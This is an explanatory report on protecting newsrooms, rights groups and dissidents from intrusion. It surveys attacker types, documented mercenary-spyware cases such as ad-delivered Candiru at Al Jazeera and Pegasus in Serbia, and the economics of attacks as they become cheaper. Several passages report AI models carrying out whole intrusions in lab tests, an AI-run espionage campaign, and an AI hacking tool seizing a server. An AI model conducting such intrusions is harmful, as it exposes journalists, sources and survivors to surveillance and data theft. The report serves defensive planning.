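# Protecting high-risk civil society organizations from automated intrusion

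## Who is at risk, who attacks them and the terms needed

Civil society organizations are bodies outside government and business that serve a public purpose, such as charities, aid agencies and human rights groups. This report also counts independent newsrooms. *Who Targets Civil Society and Why?* (Piccinelli and Stuart, 2026) describes these organizations as filling gaps in services and advocacy that governments and businesses leave. Nearly all of them now use phones, shared files and online accounts for their work, and people who dislike that work or want the money behind it try to break into these systems. Some of these attackers now have AI systems that can carry out parts of a break-in with little human labor.

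Most civil society organizations face roughly the same dangers as any small office. A "high-risk group" is an organization, or a loose circle of people, that a capable attacker is likely to single out because of what it does. Examples include newsrooms investigating a ruling family's money, exiled media (outlets that report on a country their staff had to leave), dissidents, lawyers who document torture, and aid agencies that hold lists of refugees. A dissident circle may have no office, bank account or IT staff.

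### How they differ from a small business

A bakery and a human rights group with ten employees each may well use the same laptops and email service, but they differ in who wants to break in and what happens if they succeed.

In *Breaking the machine*, Leimgruber and Lazar of the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva body that helps nonprofits with security, trace attacks on nonprofits to what these organizations do, know and have. Like a bakery, a nonprofit has money and customer records that attract thieves. Unlike a bakery, it may also be attacked by people who want to discredit it or stop its work, and some nonprofits keep testimony from people in hiding.

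The attacker may also be the state. Piccinelli and Stuart note that several Southeast Asian governments have used cybercrime laws, surveillance and disinformation to monitor and suppress civil society. A business can report an intrusion to the police, but doing so is risky for a group if the police may be responsible. Friendlier governments have often offered little help either. Christine and Thinyane (2021), in *Why civil society remains so vulnerable to cyberattacks*, found that few Asia-Pacific countries included civil society among the groups their national incident response teams serve. Most teams gave emergency help only to operators of critical infrastructure.

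DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the UK science and technology department's yearly study, found that 64% of the smallest British firms let staff reach company systems only from company-owned devices. A newsroom that depends on freelancers can hardly do the same. Reporters and activists tend to use their own phones, which hold information about their sources as well as family photographs. APC's *Cybersecurity is also about protecting rights* (2026), an article from a network of digital rights groups, adds that staff at many organizations share devices. Community IT's *2026 Nonprofit Cybersecurity Incident Report* (2026) recommends protecting staff online in their personal lives as well as at work, including against doxxing, the hostile publication of someone's private details.

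Limited budgets make these problems harder to fix. Donors usually fund specific projects, and Leimgruber and Lazar point out that this money must be spent on delivering the project, so very little goes to security staff or tools. DSIT found that even among ordinary British charities, only 38% used two-factor authentication (a login that needs something besides the password), compared with 47% of businesses. Only 17% of charities had trained staff in security over the year, down from 21%.

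The largest difference is in the harm a breach can cause. DSIT puts the median cost of a charity's most disruptive breach at £0, which is probably about right for most charities. But that figure doesn't measure the harm to a source who goes to prison because an intruder read a reporter's messages. Leimgruber and Lazar give the example of a counseling service for survivors of gender-based violence. If its records leak, an abuser may learn where a survivor now lives. APC cites a UN Women survey of women who work as rights defenders, activists and journalists, in which four in ten respondents reported offline attacks connected with online abuse.

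### Four kinds of attacker

Government buyers of mercenary spyware are police forces and intelligence agencies that buy surveillance software from a company instead of building it. They want access to a particular person's messages, contacts and location, and sometimes their phone's microphone. In 2016 the New York Times reported that NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, charged $650,000 to get into ten iPhones, plus a $500,000 setup fee, or $115,000 a phone for a client with ten targets. The figure is old, but a price on that scale explains why buyers reserve the tool for people they have chosen by name.

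State hacking units consist of government employees and mainly conduct espionage. Microsoft's yearly *Digital Defense Report* (2025) lists think tanks and NGOs among their traditional targets, along with technology companies, universities and government offices. A unit may want to know whom a rights group talks to, or what an aid agency has seen in a war zone. Its spending on one target is hard to estimate because it pays salaries and reuses its tools across many operations. It has the resources to keep trying for months, but it does not always need expensive tools. Microsoft saw Russian, Iranian and Chinese units trick people at NGOs and elsewhere into approving the attacker's login on a genuine sign-in page.

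Hackers for hire break into accounts for a client, who may be a company under investigation, a party to a lawsuit or a politician. The client generally wants access to the target's email. The cheapest services are often fraudulent. In 2019 researchers from Google and the University of California, San Diego posed as customers of 27 such services. The services typically charged a few hundred dollars an account, and only five attacked the accounts the researchers named. Firms that work for corporate clients charge more and keep trying for longer.

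Most attacks come from criminals who want money. According to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), at least 52% of attacks with a known motive were for financial gain, while 4% were for espionage alone. These figures cover Microsoft's customers in general, and the mix of attacks on a human rights group may be quite different. Criminals put very little effort into any one target because they send the same message to thousands of people. In the following year's edition, Microsoft (2026) describes an economy of specialists in which one gang steals passwords, another sells access, and a third uses ransomware to lock the victim's files and demand payment.

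These categories overlap, since a government can hire a private intruder and criminals can sell what they find to anyone. Hacktivists, who are volunteers with a cause, also attack organizations, but they more often take a website offline than read anyone's mail. The four categories are still useful for planning. A food bank can mostly prepare for criminals, while an exiled newsroom also has to prepare for someone willing to spend six figures to target its editor.

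### One message to a reporter's phone

Suppose a reporter at an exiled newspaper receives a message from a stranger who claims to work in a ministry back home. The stranger offers documents and sends a link.

She taps it and sees what looks like the login page of her email service. When she types her password, the attacker gets it, even though nothing in her phone has malfunctioned. This is phishing, which means tricking someone into giving up a password or opening something harmful.

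Suppose instead that the link leads to a page that doesn't require her to enter anything. Her browser contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make the software do what its owner did not intend. For example, the browser might mishandle a certain kind of malformed picture and run data in it as commands. The page contains an exploit, working code that takes advantage of the flaw. The exploit installs spyware, and she may not notice anything wrong.

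Vulnerabilities are common. Nearly 40,000 entered the public catalog in the first half of 2026, according to Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026). The usual remedy is a patch, a corrected version of the software that its maker releases as an update. If the browser's maker patched this flaw in March and the reporter installed the update, the exploit fails. If she kept postponing it, she is at greater risk than before March, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Microsoft's own team of test intruders writes that "a patch is also a disclosure" in a summary of the report (Microsoft, 2026).

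A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has not yet issued a fix, so called because the maker has had zero days to prepare one. Newsroom staff who install every update promptly are as exposed to that vulnerability as those who don't. Good zero-days are scarce and expensive, and using one risks revealing it, so attackers tend to save them for targets they particularly value.

In the last version of the story, the reporter never taps anything. Her phone has to process an incoming message before displaying it, and a flaw in the code that does this may be enough to let an attacker in. An attack that needs no action by the victim is called a zero-click attack, and training people to spot suspicious links will not stop it. Readers new to the subject often confuse the term with zero-day, which refers to a flaw that has no fix yet. A zero-click attack can use an old flaw on a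 phone that nobody has updated, and an attack that uses a zero-day may still need the victim to tap.

Encrypted messaging does not protect her in any of the spyware versions. End-to-end encryption keeps a message unreadable as it travels between two phones, but APC notes that this protection depends on neither device being compromised. Spyware on her phone reads the messages after the app has decrypted them.

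### The steps of an intrusion, and which of them AI performs

The message was one step in a longer process. First, someone noticed who was writing about the ministry and found her number. The next step was getting in. After that, an intruder usually tries to keep access even if the device restarts or the password changes. In a mailbox, this can be as simple as adding the intruder's own device as an approved second login factor. The last step is taking data, which in an organization's network often means moving from the first computer to others that hold more.

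Automated intrusion capability is software, now usually built on AI models, that carries out some or all of these steps with little human labor. Software has automated some of this work for decades, for instance by scanning the internet for outdated servers. AI models can now also do the parts that used to need human judgment: writing a believable message to a particular person, finding a vulnerability, turning it into an exploit, and deciding what to try next when an attempt fails.

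Microsoft's 2026 summary dates the shift from AI-assisted to automated intrusion. In autumn 2025, AI helped run an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, discovered and reported. Between April and June 2026, models completed entire intrusions in laboratory tests. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had a similar result with GPT-5.5 on a simulated corporate network that it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The first documented case of automated ransomware extortion against a real victim followed in early July.

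So AI can now perform every step after the choice of target, under some conditions. The imitation network in the 32-step test had nobody defending it. In the related real intrusions that Microsoft has seen, the AI got in through internet-facing services running software with known flaws that an update would have fixed. Microsoft also reports that the volume of such activity remains low and that people still direct most complex intrusions. These results are about company networks and servers, and they do not show an AI system carrying out a zero-click attack on a reporter's phone by itself.

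### Counting the attacks

The best recent count of attacks on nonprofits comes from Britain, where DSIT found that 28% of charities, or about 57,000, had a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, compared with 43% of businesses. The survey ran between August and December 2025, and Civil Society's *Concern as figures show fewer charities prioritise cybersecurity* gives the sample as 1,085 charities. Phishing accounts for most of the reports, with 25% of all charities reporting it and only 2% falling victim to any other kind of computer crime. Of the charities that had a breach or attack, 11% reported a bad outcome such as lost money or data. DSIT warns that its numbers may be too low, since respondents can report only what they noticed and were willing to admit. Charities probably miss more attacks than businesses do, because fewer of them have the tools to notice, so their lower rate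 is weak evidence that they are safer.

International organizations report more security incidents. In the *2025 State of Humanitarian and Development Cybersecurity Report* (2025), 53% of respondents had suffered a security breach or other critical data incident, down from 65% a year earlier. Only 30 organizations answered, so the 12-point drop amounts to about four of them.

Mierzwa, Paliszkiewicz and Skarzyńska (2026), in *Trends in Non-Profit Cybersecurity*, count publicly reported incidents instead of asking victims. Staff and students at Kean University in New Jersey have searched public sources since 2023, with a senior analyst checking each entry, and had found 463 cases by September 2025. Data breaches were the most common type, followed by ransomware. The count misses incidents that were never made public, and nonprofits generally have no duty to report them. The United States, the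 United Kingdom and Germany have the most cases, which likely reflects where incidents reach the press more than where activists are in danger.

The very large numbers in circulation count threats, not successful intrusions. Leimgruber and Lazar cite more than 590,000 "threats" to the nonprofit sector since 2018, from a CyberPeace Institute database. The NonProfit Times' *NPO Authentication Attacks Skyrocketing* reports data from Okta, a company that handles logins, in which threats equaled 78% of nonprofit authentications, up from 18% a year before. The article concludes that nearly four in five login attempts were fraudulent, which is correct only if Okta includes threats in its count of authentications. If Okta counts them separately, the share is 44%. Either way, these are attempts, and one machine guessing passwords can make thousands of them in an afternoon without getting into any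 account.

Microsoft's warnings to customers targeted by state units come closest to isolating the attackers that a high-risk group fears most. Think tanks and NGOs received 7% of these warnings between July 2024 and June 2025, the fourth-largest share of any sector. Microsoft's 2020 report, cited by Christine and Thinyane, ranked NGOs as the most targeted sector, with 32% of state-backed activity. That figure is still quoted but is out of date. The lower share does not show that attacks on NGOs have fallen, because a share also shrinks when attacks on everyone else grow, and Microsoft has since changed its categories. Both figures also cover only what Microsoft can see, which excludes most spyware that enters phones through messaging apps. Victims of this spyware seldom notice anything they could report in a survey, so what the public knows about it comes mainly from investigators who examined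 phones one at a time.

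## What the documented spyware cases show

An investigation of a spyware attack can establish that someone tried to break into a device, that the attempt succeeded, whose spyware was used, and which government was the customer. Each finding needs its own evidence, and few cases have evidence for all four. News reports often confuse these findings and present the number of people targeted as the number whose phones were infected.

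### Al Jazeera: spyware through an advertisement

On October 15, 2026, the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, reported that spyware had reached devices at the Qatari news network Al Jazeera through ordinary online advertisements. The spyware came from Candiru, an Israeli company that sells to governments. The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* calls this the first technical demonstration that targeted ads have infected real devices with zero-click mercenary spyware.

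The method depends on how websites and apps sell advertising space. When a page with an empty ad slot loads, an automated auction system sends possible buyers details about the device. These usually include an advertising ID, a number that lets advertisers recognize the same phone in different apps. Buyers' software places bids, and the winner's ad appears within a fraction of a second. According to Citizen Lab, these auctions handle hundreds of billions of bids and sales a day. The device details that help advertisers reach likely customers can also help someone find a particular journalist.

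Discover-Tech, an Israeli firm that presented itself as an advertising business, bought space in these auctions on behalf of spyware companies. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* reports that the firm's customers could select targets by advertising ID, browser identifier or internet address. The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Traces Zero-Click Candiru Spyware Infections at Al Jazeera* (2026) explains what happened when a Discover-Tech ad loaded. Code in the ad sent the device's advertising ID and internet address to a Discover-Tech server, which checked whether the device belonged to a target. The server returned attack code to targets' devices and nothing to the rest, whose users saw an ordinary ad. The attack code ran immediately in the browser or app, sometimes while the ad was loading out of sight. The advertising companies that carried the ad could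 have inspected it and found nothing harmful, because the ad itself didn't contain the attack code.

Al Jazeera's security team noticed the intrusion and called in Citizen Lab, according to *Israel Was Inside Al Jazeera's Computers*, a post by a former employee (Eldin, 2026). Al Jazeera gave Citizen Lab its traffic logs, which record the outside servers that each device contacted. Infected devices always contacted a Discover-Tech ad server, then a Candiru server that screens devices, then a server that runs the spyware. Al Jazeera also recovered a Windows program file from one device. Its code used the same distinctive techniques as a Candiru tool that Citizen Lab had analyzed in 2021, so the researchers have high confidence that the spyware was Candiru's.

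Nobody captured the exploit, so the researchers reconstructed the break-in from the servers and code around it. The vulnerability remains unknown, as does whether an update would have fixed it.

Citizen Lab found that the attackers targeted at least 45 Al Jazeera devices in 2024 and 2025. Several outlets reported these as 45 infections. In The Record, Smalley's *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (2026) described infected devices belonging to at least 45 journalists. CBC News did the same in a passage quoted in Heer's *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (2026). EconoTimes states that 45 is not a count of confirmed infections. The Guardian, as quoted in Slashdot's *First-Ever Public Confirmation of 'Zero-Click' Spyware Delivered Via Targeted Ads* (2026), reported that Citizen Lab believed the spyware had compromised dozens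 of devices, which is an estimate rather than a count. The evidence reported so far supports at least 45 targeted devices, more than one infected device, and a copy of the spyware obtained from one of them. A targeted device can escape infection if, for example, the exploit doesn't work on its software version.

The customer is also unknown. Eldin blames Israel in the title, but the evidence concerns two Israeli companies, and Candiru sells to governments elsewhere. Meineck and Dachwitz (2026), in *Der Trojaner kam per Online-Werbung*, call the attackers unknown. The network's history is a reason for caution about blaming Israel. In 2020, hackers broke into 36 devices belonging to its journalists with Pegasus, the spyware of another Israeli company, NSO Group. The suspected customers were Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to CyberScoop's *Zero-click iPhone exploit, NSO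 Group spyware used to target Mideast journalists*.

Discover-Tech's ads reached far beyond Al Jazeera. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* that the firm bid on 3.77 billion ad showings across almost 200,000 apps and sites in four months of 2026. Smalley adds that the ads appeared on the internal networks of dozens of government agencies and international organizations. Most people who saw the ads received no attack code, but they were still exposed to tracking, since every ad could report the device that displayed it. Google and IAB Europe, an advertising trade group, had both listed Discover-Tech as an approved vendor since 2020 and removed it only after Citizen Lab shared its findings.

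On October 21, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Zero-click spyware uses ads to target reporters* described no-click advertising malware as "extremely unusual". A report the next day described criminals using it. The security company iVerify had found that a soccer ad on Instagram triggered an attack on the iPhone of a financial institution's employee as the employee scrolled past. The attackers took login credentials and searched for cryptocurrency. *Hackers are turning web browsing into a spyware trap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attack depended on a vulnerability in specific versions of the phone's software, and that iVerify advised keeping phones updated. Newsrooms of no interest to governments may therefore face the same kind of attack, though updates can probably stop the criminal version more often.

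### Serbia: a student, a rector and a reporter

Serbia's student-led protest movement grew out of anti-corruption protests in November 2024. In 2026 the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, documented at least 14 people who had received threat notifications from Apple, which the company sends to users it believes have been targeted with mercenary spyware. They included students, other activists and an opposition member of parliament. SHARE noted that the attacks came as local elections on March 29 approached.

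One member of the student movement let investigators examine data from the iPhone that had prompted such a warning. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirms that a zero-click exploit aimed at iMessage, Apple's messaging app, infected the phone with Pegasus. The traces date from December 2025 and January 2026, and there may have been other infections. The spyware's operator had complete access to the phone. Citizen Lab published the case at the activist's request but withheld the person's name and the exact date of the infection.

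It is unclear whether an update would have prevented this infection, because the published details conflict. Citizen Lab believes that Apple has "subsequently" patched the flaw, as of iOS 18.4.1, but Apple released that version on April 16, 2025, about eight months before the infection. If the version number and the infection dates are both right, the phone was missing a fix that was already available, and the case is a good argument for installing updates. If the fix came after the attack, as "subsequently" suggests, then the version number or the dates must be wrong, and the exploit was a zero-day that no update could have stopped.

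In October, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of the students, had been hacked with Pegasus that year. It also reported that Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor, had received an Apple notification. Citizen Lab treats such notifications as strong evidence of targeting, but it doesn't claim that spyware infected Bajić's phone. The 14 earlier notifications likewise indicate targeting, and only some of the recipients' phones have yielded evidence of infection.

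Citizen Lab describes the attacks as part of broader state repression. NSO Group says it sells only to governments, and the choice of victims suggests that the attackers had an interest in Serbian politics. But traces of Pegasus on a phone don't show which office was using the spyware.

Amnesty International came closer to naming an operator when it investigated NoviSpy, a less sophisticated spyware program for Android phones, in *A Digital Prison* (2024). In February 2024, Serbian police stopped Slaviša Milanov, a local journalist, and took him to a station, where he had to leave his phone. He gave no one his passcode. When he got the phone back, he noticed that some settings had changed and contacted Amnesty. Its specialists found that someone had unlocked the phone with a tool from Cellebrite, which sells such products to police, and had installed NoviSpy. Amnesty traced NoviSpy to Serbia's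 security agency, the BIA, which rejected the finding.

An attacker who has the phone in hand can skip the most expensive part of a Pegasus attack, which is finding a flaw in a messaging app. Police can get the phone by stopping the owner's car. But the owner then knows when the phone was out of reach, and in Milanov's case this helped expose the spyware.

### Intellexa: the vendor's side

Most of what is known about spyware comes from its victims' phones. In December 2025 the news organizations Inside Story and Haaretz, with the WAV Research Collective, published material from documents, marketing brochures and training videos they had obtained from inside Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* sets out the technical findings.

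It also reports a recent attack that Amnesty investigated separately. In summer 2025, a human rights lawyer from Balochistan, a province of Pakistan, received a WhatsApp message with a link from an unknown number. Amnesty attributes the link to Predator because of how its server behaved and because it resembled earlier Predator links. This was the first reported sign of Predator in Pakistan. Amnesty describes it as an attempted attack, so the case shows that someone targeted the lawyer but not that the spyware got in.

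Predator relies almost entirely on links of this kind, so an attack fails if the target doesn't open one. Every link is also a risk for the sender, since a target who finds it suspicious may pass it to an investigator, who can study the server behind it.

The leaked documents describe ways around both problems. Some of Intellexa's systems let the customer insert an infection link into the target's ordinary browsing with the cooperation of a mobile operator or internet provider, though this has become harder as more websites encrypt their traffic. A newer system, Aladdin, infected devices through advertising. The customer would obtain the target's internet address, for instance from a mobile operator in its own country, and pay for a malicious ad to appear on the target's device. Viewing the ad was enough to infect the device. Based on the servers it could observe, Amnesty International believes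 that Predator systems in active use supported Aladdin in 2024. The leak revealed the design of such an attack almost a year before Al Jazeera's logs recorded one by a different vendor.

A training video from mid-2023 shows an Intellexa instructor connecting to a customer's live system through TeamViewer, a common remote-access program. The program lists at least ten customer systems. From the remote computer, the instructor could reach the login page of the dashboard where customers choose targets and read what the spyware has collected. Spyware companies usually insist that they have no such access once a customer's system is running. Amnesty notes that the video doesn't establish access to every customer, or at all times. But if a government used Predator to collect a source's messages, they may also have been exposed to a foreign company's support staff. Tal Dilian, Intellexa's founder,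 replied through a lawyer that he had committed no crime and had not operated any cyber system "in Greece or anywhere else".

The leaked documents also confirmed attributions to Predator that researchers had made years earlier from outside evidence. An internal vendor page from 2020 lists file names and settings that match spyware Citizen Lab had found while investigating attacks on people connected with Egypt, including the opposition politician Ayman Nour. The phone of Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek investigative journalist, carried the same traces as an infected iPhone from the Egyptian investigation. The confirmation is some reason to trust similar attributions in cases where no leak has occurred.

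### Egypt: fake login pages

An intruder can get a journalist's messages without spyware. In 2026 Access Now, a digital rights group that runs a security helpline, reported that hackers for hire had targeted Egyptian journalists critical of their government. The attackers used phishing pages to request both the password and the one-time code meant to protect the account.

An Apple or Google account may hold a backup of its owner's phone, along with photographs, contacts and email. Someone who gets into the account can learn much of what spyware would have revealed, at a fraction of the price. Apple and Google had no vulnerability to patch, because the attacker was using fake login pages.

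This sort of evidence consists mostly of messages, web addresses and the servers behind them. It can link several attacks to one group, and the range of that group's targets can suggest that it works for clients. It rarely reveals who paid for the attacks, since that would take a leak, a court case or a former employee willing to talk.

### Paragon: journalists in Italy and elsewhere in Europe

Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel, had said it sold its Graphite spyware only to democracies. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that Graphite had targeted them. One was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage. Apple sent its own warnings in late April, and two journalists who received them let Citizen Lab examine their iPhones. They were Ciro Pellegrino, who runs Fanpage's Naples newsroom, and a prominent European journalist who asked to remain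 anonymous.

In *Graphite Caught* (2025), Citizen Lab reported that the phone of a journalist who remained anonymous had communicated with a Paragon server in January and early February. The same iMessage account appeared in the logs of that phone and a second journalist's, and Citizen Lab concluded that it had been used to deliver a zero-click attack. Since each Paragon customer would normally have its own infrastructure, Citizen Lab inferred that a single customer had targeted both journalists.

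The anonymous journalist's phone was running iOS 18.2.1 when it was attacked. Apple told Citizen Lab that it had fixed the flaw in iOS 18.3.1, released on February 10, 2025. The attack took place before that release, so the exploit was a zero-day, and no update available at the time would have fixed the flaw.

Cancellato's case is less certain. When Citizen Lab published its findings in June 2025, it had not forensically confirmed that the spyware had entered his Android phone. It warned that the missing traces did not prove the phone was clean, because Android keeps the relevant logs irregularly. It was also disputed which of the spyware's customers had targeted him. An Italian parliamentary committee acknowledged that the country's intelligence services had used Graphite against members of a group that rescues migrants at sea, but it found no evidence that they had used it against Cancellato.

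### The ways in compared

| Case | Way in | What the victim had to do | Patch available at the time? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Jazeera, 2024–2025 | Online ad that fetched attack code for selected devices | Nothing, apart from using a site or app with ads | Unknown, because nobody captured the exploit | The network's security team noticed it and shared logs with Citizen Lab |
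| Serbian student activist, 2025–2026 | iMessage | Nothing | Yes, if the published version and dates are right | Apple warned the activist |
| Slaviša Milanov, Serbia, 2024 (NoviSpy) | Phone left at a police station | Part with the phone | Unclear; the intruder had the phone in hand | He noticed changed settings |
| Lawyer in Pakistan, 2025 (Predator) | Link sent over WhatsApp | Open the link | Unknown | Amnesty International examined the link |
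| Egyptian journalists (hackers for hire) | Imitation login pages | Enter a password and code | Does not apply, as there was no software flaw | Access Now investigated the phishing |
| Journalists in Europe, 2025 (Paragon) | iMessage | Nothing | No | Apple warned them |

Caution about links and login pages could have stopped the attacks in Pakistan and Egypt, but not the others. Security training for journalists has long focused on suspicious messages, and Eldin complains, with some justification, that this was useless at Al Jazeera. The training is still worth having because criminals and hackers for hire continue to rely on phishing, and even Predator's operators usually needed someone to tap a link.

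The table understates the value of software updates. The Serbian student's phone is the only one listed that an available patch might have protected, but an exploit that fails because a phone is up to date usually leaves its owner with nothing to report, so most attacks that updates prevent are missing from the case record. The same is true of attacks prevented by protective phone settings.

Most of these victims also found out only because Apple, WhatsApp or a security team told them that something was wrong. The exception is Milanov, who knew exactly when his phone had been out of his hands.

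### The cases that nobody hears about

An attack becomes publicly known only if several conditions are met. The victim has to receive a warning or become suspicious, know whom to ask, and find a specialist who has time to look. Enough traces must survive on the device. The victim must then agree to publication, which may be dangerous if they or their relatives still live under the government concerned. The known cases are therefore not a representative sample of attacks.

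The leaked Intellexa training video provides rare evidence of a target who would otherwise be absent from the public record. It shows the log of an attempt to infect a real person's phone in Kazakhstan, including the person's internet address and the phone's software. The attempt apparently failed, and the target may still not know about it. According to Amnesty International, no one has identified any victims of Predator targeting in Kazakhstan. When the leaks appeared, Google announced that it was notifying the owners of several hundred accounts in Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Angola, Egypt and other countries that they were likely Predator targets. Very few of these people have become public cases.

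How spyware reaches a device affects the chance of discovery. A malicious link stays in the victim's messages, where an investigator can find it months later, while a zero-click attack may leave nothing that the victim can see. Citizen Lab's researchers warned in 2020, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that the move to such attacks "increases the likelihood of abuse going undetected". Advertising makes abuse even harder to detect, because data about a device passes through many companies. Experts interviewed by the Committee to Protect Journalists said it was hard to confirm when someone had used such data to target a journalist.

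Vendors also try to keep their products out of the record. The leaked Intellexa page describes a part of Predator that deletes the spyware under certain conditions to keep investigators from finding it. It also explains how Predator limits its use of the battery and mobile data so that the device's owner doesn't become suspicious. Vendors that hide their spyware well are named in fewer cases, so a company that appears often in public reports may be more widely used than its rivals, or it may be worse at avoiding detection.

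Whether an attack is documented also depends on resources. Al Jazeera had a security team and had kept the traffic logs that Citizen Lab needed to reconstruct the sequence of servers. An exiled newsroom of eight people using their own phones generally has neither. In Serbia, a local group that knew the movement and had links to foreign laboratories helped uncover the cases. A similar wave of attacks in a country without such a group might go unreported.

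The published cases probably also exaggerate some dangers. Pegasus on a rector's phone makes news around the world, but a stolen email password at a small charity does not, so spyware looks like a larger share of all attacks than it is. Investigators also tend to look where they have found spyware before.

For these reasons, a group can't use the cases to work out how likely it is to be attacked, or which vendor or country is the worst. The cases are much better evidence of what is possible. One confirmed infection proves that a method works against a real person, and a group with similar enemies has reason to prepare for it. A lack of cases in a country is very weak evidence that activists there are safe.

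### Whether AI played a part

Investigators have not documented any use of AI in these cases. Discover-Tech's system was highly automated, but it selected devices by checking their identifiers against a customer's choices, which ordinary software can do. A large role for AI is also unlikely in most cases because all the dated attacks in the table had begun by January 2026, several months before AI models first completed whole intrusions in laboratory tests.

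This doesn't rule AI out, since the available evidence would rarely reveal it. Traces on a phone can connect an infection to a vendor's server, but they don't show whether an engineer or an AI model found the vulnerability. In the Al Jazeera case, the investigators didn't have the exploit. A phishing message written by a model may look just like one written by a person with good Arabic. Anthropic discovered the AI-run espionage campaign of autumn 2025 because the attackers were using its models, but a laboratory that examines victims' phones can't observe the attacker's work in a comparable way.

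The cases show that these operations took a lot of human work. Intellexa's developers adapted its exploits, its support staff connected to customers' systems, and its instructors trained the support staff. Discover-Tech spent years maintaining its standing as an approved advertising company. Customers paid for all of this work, and the cost has been one of the few limits on how many people they could target.

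## How automation changes the odds for small organizations

Spyware customers pick their targets by name, so a charity that no government cares about has had little to fear from them. Most such charities have also escaped serious harm from ordinary intruders, despite old software and weak passwords. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) attributes this kind of luck to a shortage of skilled attackers and argues that AI is ending it.

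### Why weak security was often good enough

Murphy and Stone's paper is about companies. A few, such as Google, can quickly find and fix flaws in their own systems. Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for companies that run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. They cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

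Attackers could have broken into many more small organizations than they did, but they didn't have enough people. Before AI, most steps of an intrusion required a trained person, and many trained people could earn a good living legally. Those who turned to crime went after victims likely to be profitable. The risk of arrest kept others away, because investigators can often recognize an attacker from reused code or regular working hours.

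A company that spent little on security was therefore making a fairly sensible bet, and each year without a breach seemed to confirm it. Murphy and Stone add that companies rarely pay for the harm a breach does to their customers, so the bet looks better to them than it should. Nonprofits have a similar problem. The director of a counseling service may care a great deal about the survivors whose records it keeps, but a security budget based on the service's own past losses will leave out the harm a breach would do to those survivors.

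AI weakens each of the limits on attackers. Someone who used to spend days on one intrusion can hand most of it to an AI system and start several more. People with no training can attempt attacks that were beyond them. Murphy and Stone also expect AI-run attacks to show fewer of the personal habits that give attackers away, so the threat of arrest would deter attackers less. This matters less for dissidents and exiled newsrooms targeted by state hacking units, which would not be arrested at home anyway.

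Even if attackers now hold back to avoid provoking governments into a response, Murphy and Stone doubt that this restraint can last when many more people are able to attack. They also point out that attackers are bad at predicting the damage they will cause. The gang behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause shortages.

Trailing-edge organizations will also have less time to react. Before the 2017 attack by WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers, organizations had about two months to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw it used. That same year, Equifax, an American credit agency, updated most of its systems within days of a warning but missed one old web application. Intruders began using it two months later, and the company took another 76 days to notice. Murphy and Stone expect AI to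 turn public descriptions of flaws into working exploits much faster, and to find overlooked applications sooner.

### The attacker's calculation

An attack is worth attempting when *pV* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the data to the attacker and *C* is the cost of the attempt.

The figures in this example are invented. A small charity holds donor records that a criminal could sell for $2,000, and an attempt to steal them has a 5% chance of success. The attempt therefore earns an average of $100 (5% of $2,000). If it requires a skilled intruder whose time costs $1,000, the criminal loses an average of $900 and will look elsewhere. If an AI system can make the same attempt for $20, the criminal gains an average of $80.

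| | Manual attempt | Automated attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,000 | $20 |
| Average result for the attacker | $900 loss | $80 gain |
| Lowest value worth attacking, at a 5% chance of success | $20,000 | $400 |
| Lowest chance of success worth attacking, for data worth $2,000 | 50% | 1% |
| Targets that a $100,000 budget reaches | 100 | 5,000 |
| Expected break-ins at a 5% chance | 5 | 250 |

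For a defender, the most important row is the lowest chance of success at which an attack pays. A manual attack would not be worth a criminal's time even if almost half of all attempts on the charity succeeded. To make automated attacks unprofitable too, the charity has to keep the chance of success below 1%. That is much harder but not hopeless, because many automated attacks depend on a particular known flaw or a leaked password. If the charity fixes enough of these to reduce the chance from 5% to 0.5%, an attempt that costs $20 brings in only $10 on average.

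The example also suggests that the newly exposed organizations are those whose data is worth between $400 and $20,000 to somebody. An exiled newsroom's data may be worth far more. If a government would pay $200,000 to learn who the newsroom's sources are, a 5% chance of finding out is worth $10,000, so attacking by hand already made sense. Automation makes more difference to the people around the newsroom, because the same government can now afford to target the newsroom's freelancers, its accountant and the small groups it works with, any of whom may know some of the same names.

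The actual cost of an attack varies widely. The Dutch national cybersecurity center tested ARTEX, a free AI hacking tool, in its laboratory. *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the tool took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2. The server ran GitLab, which teams use to store and manage code. Attacks on real networks can use far more computing. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes an espionage case from October 2026 in which the planning part of the system alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that AI models process. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost $140, which is too much to spend on attacking the charity in the example. But some attackers pay nothing for computing because they steal the access keys to other people's AI accounts.

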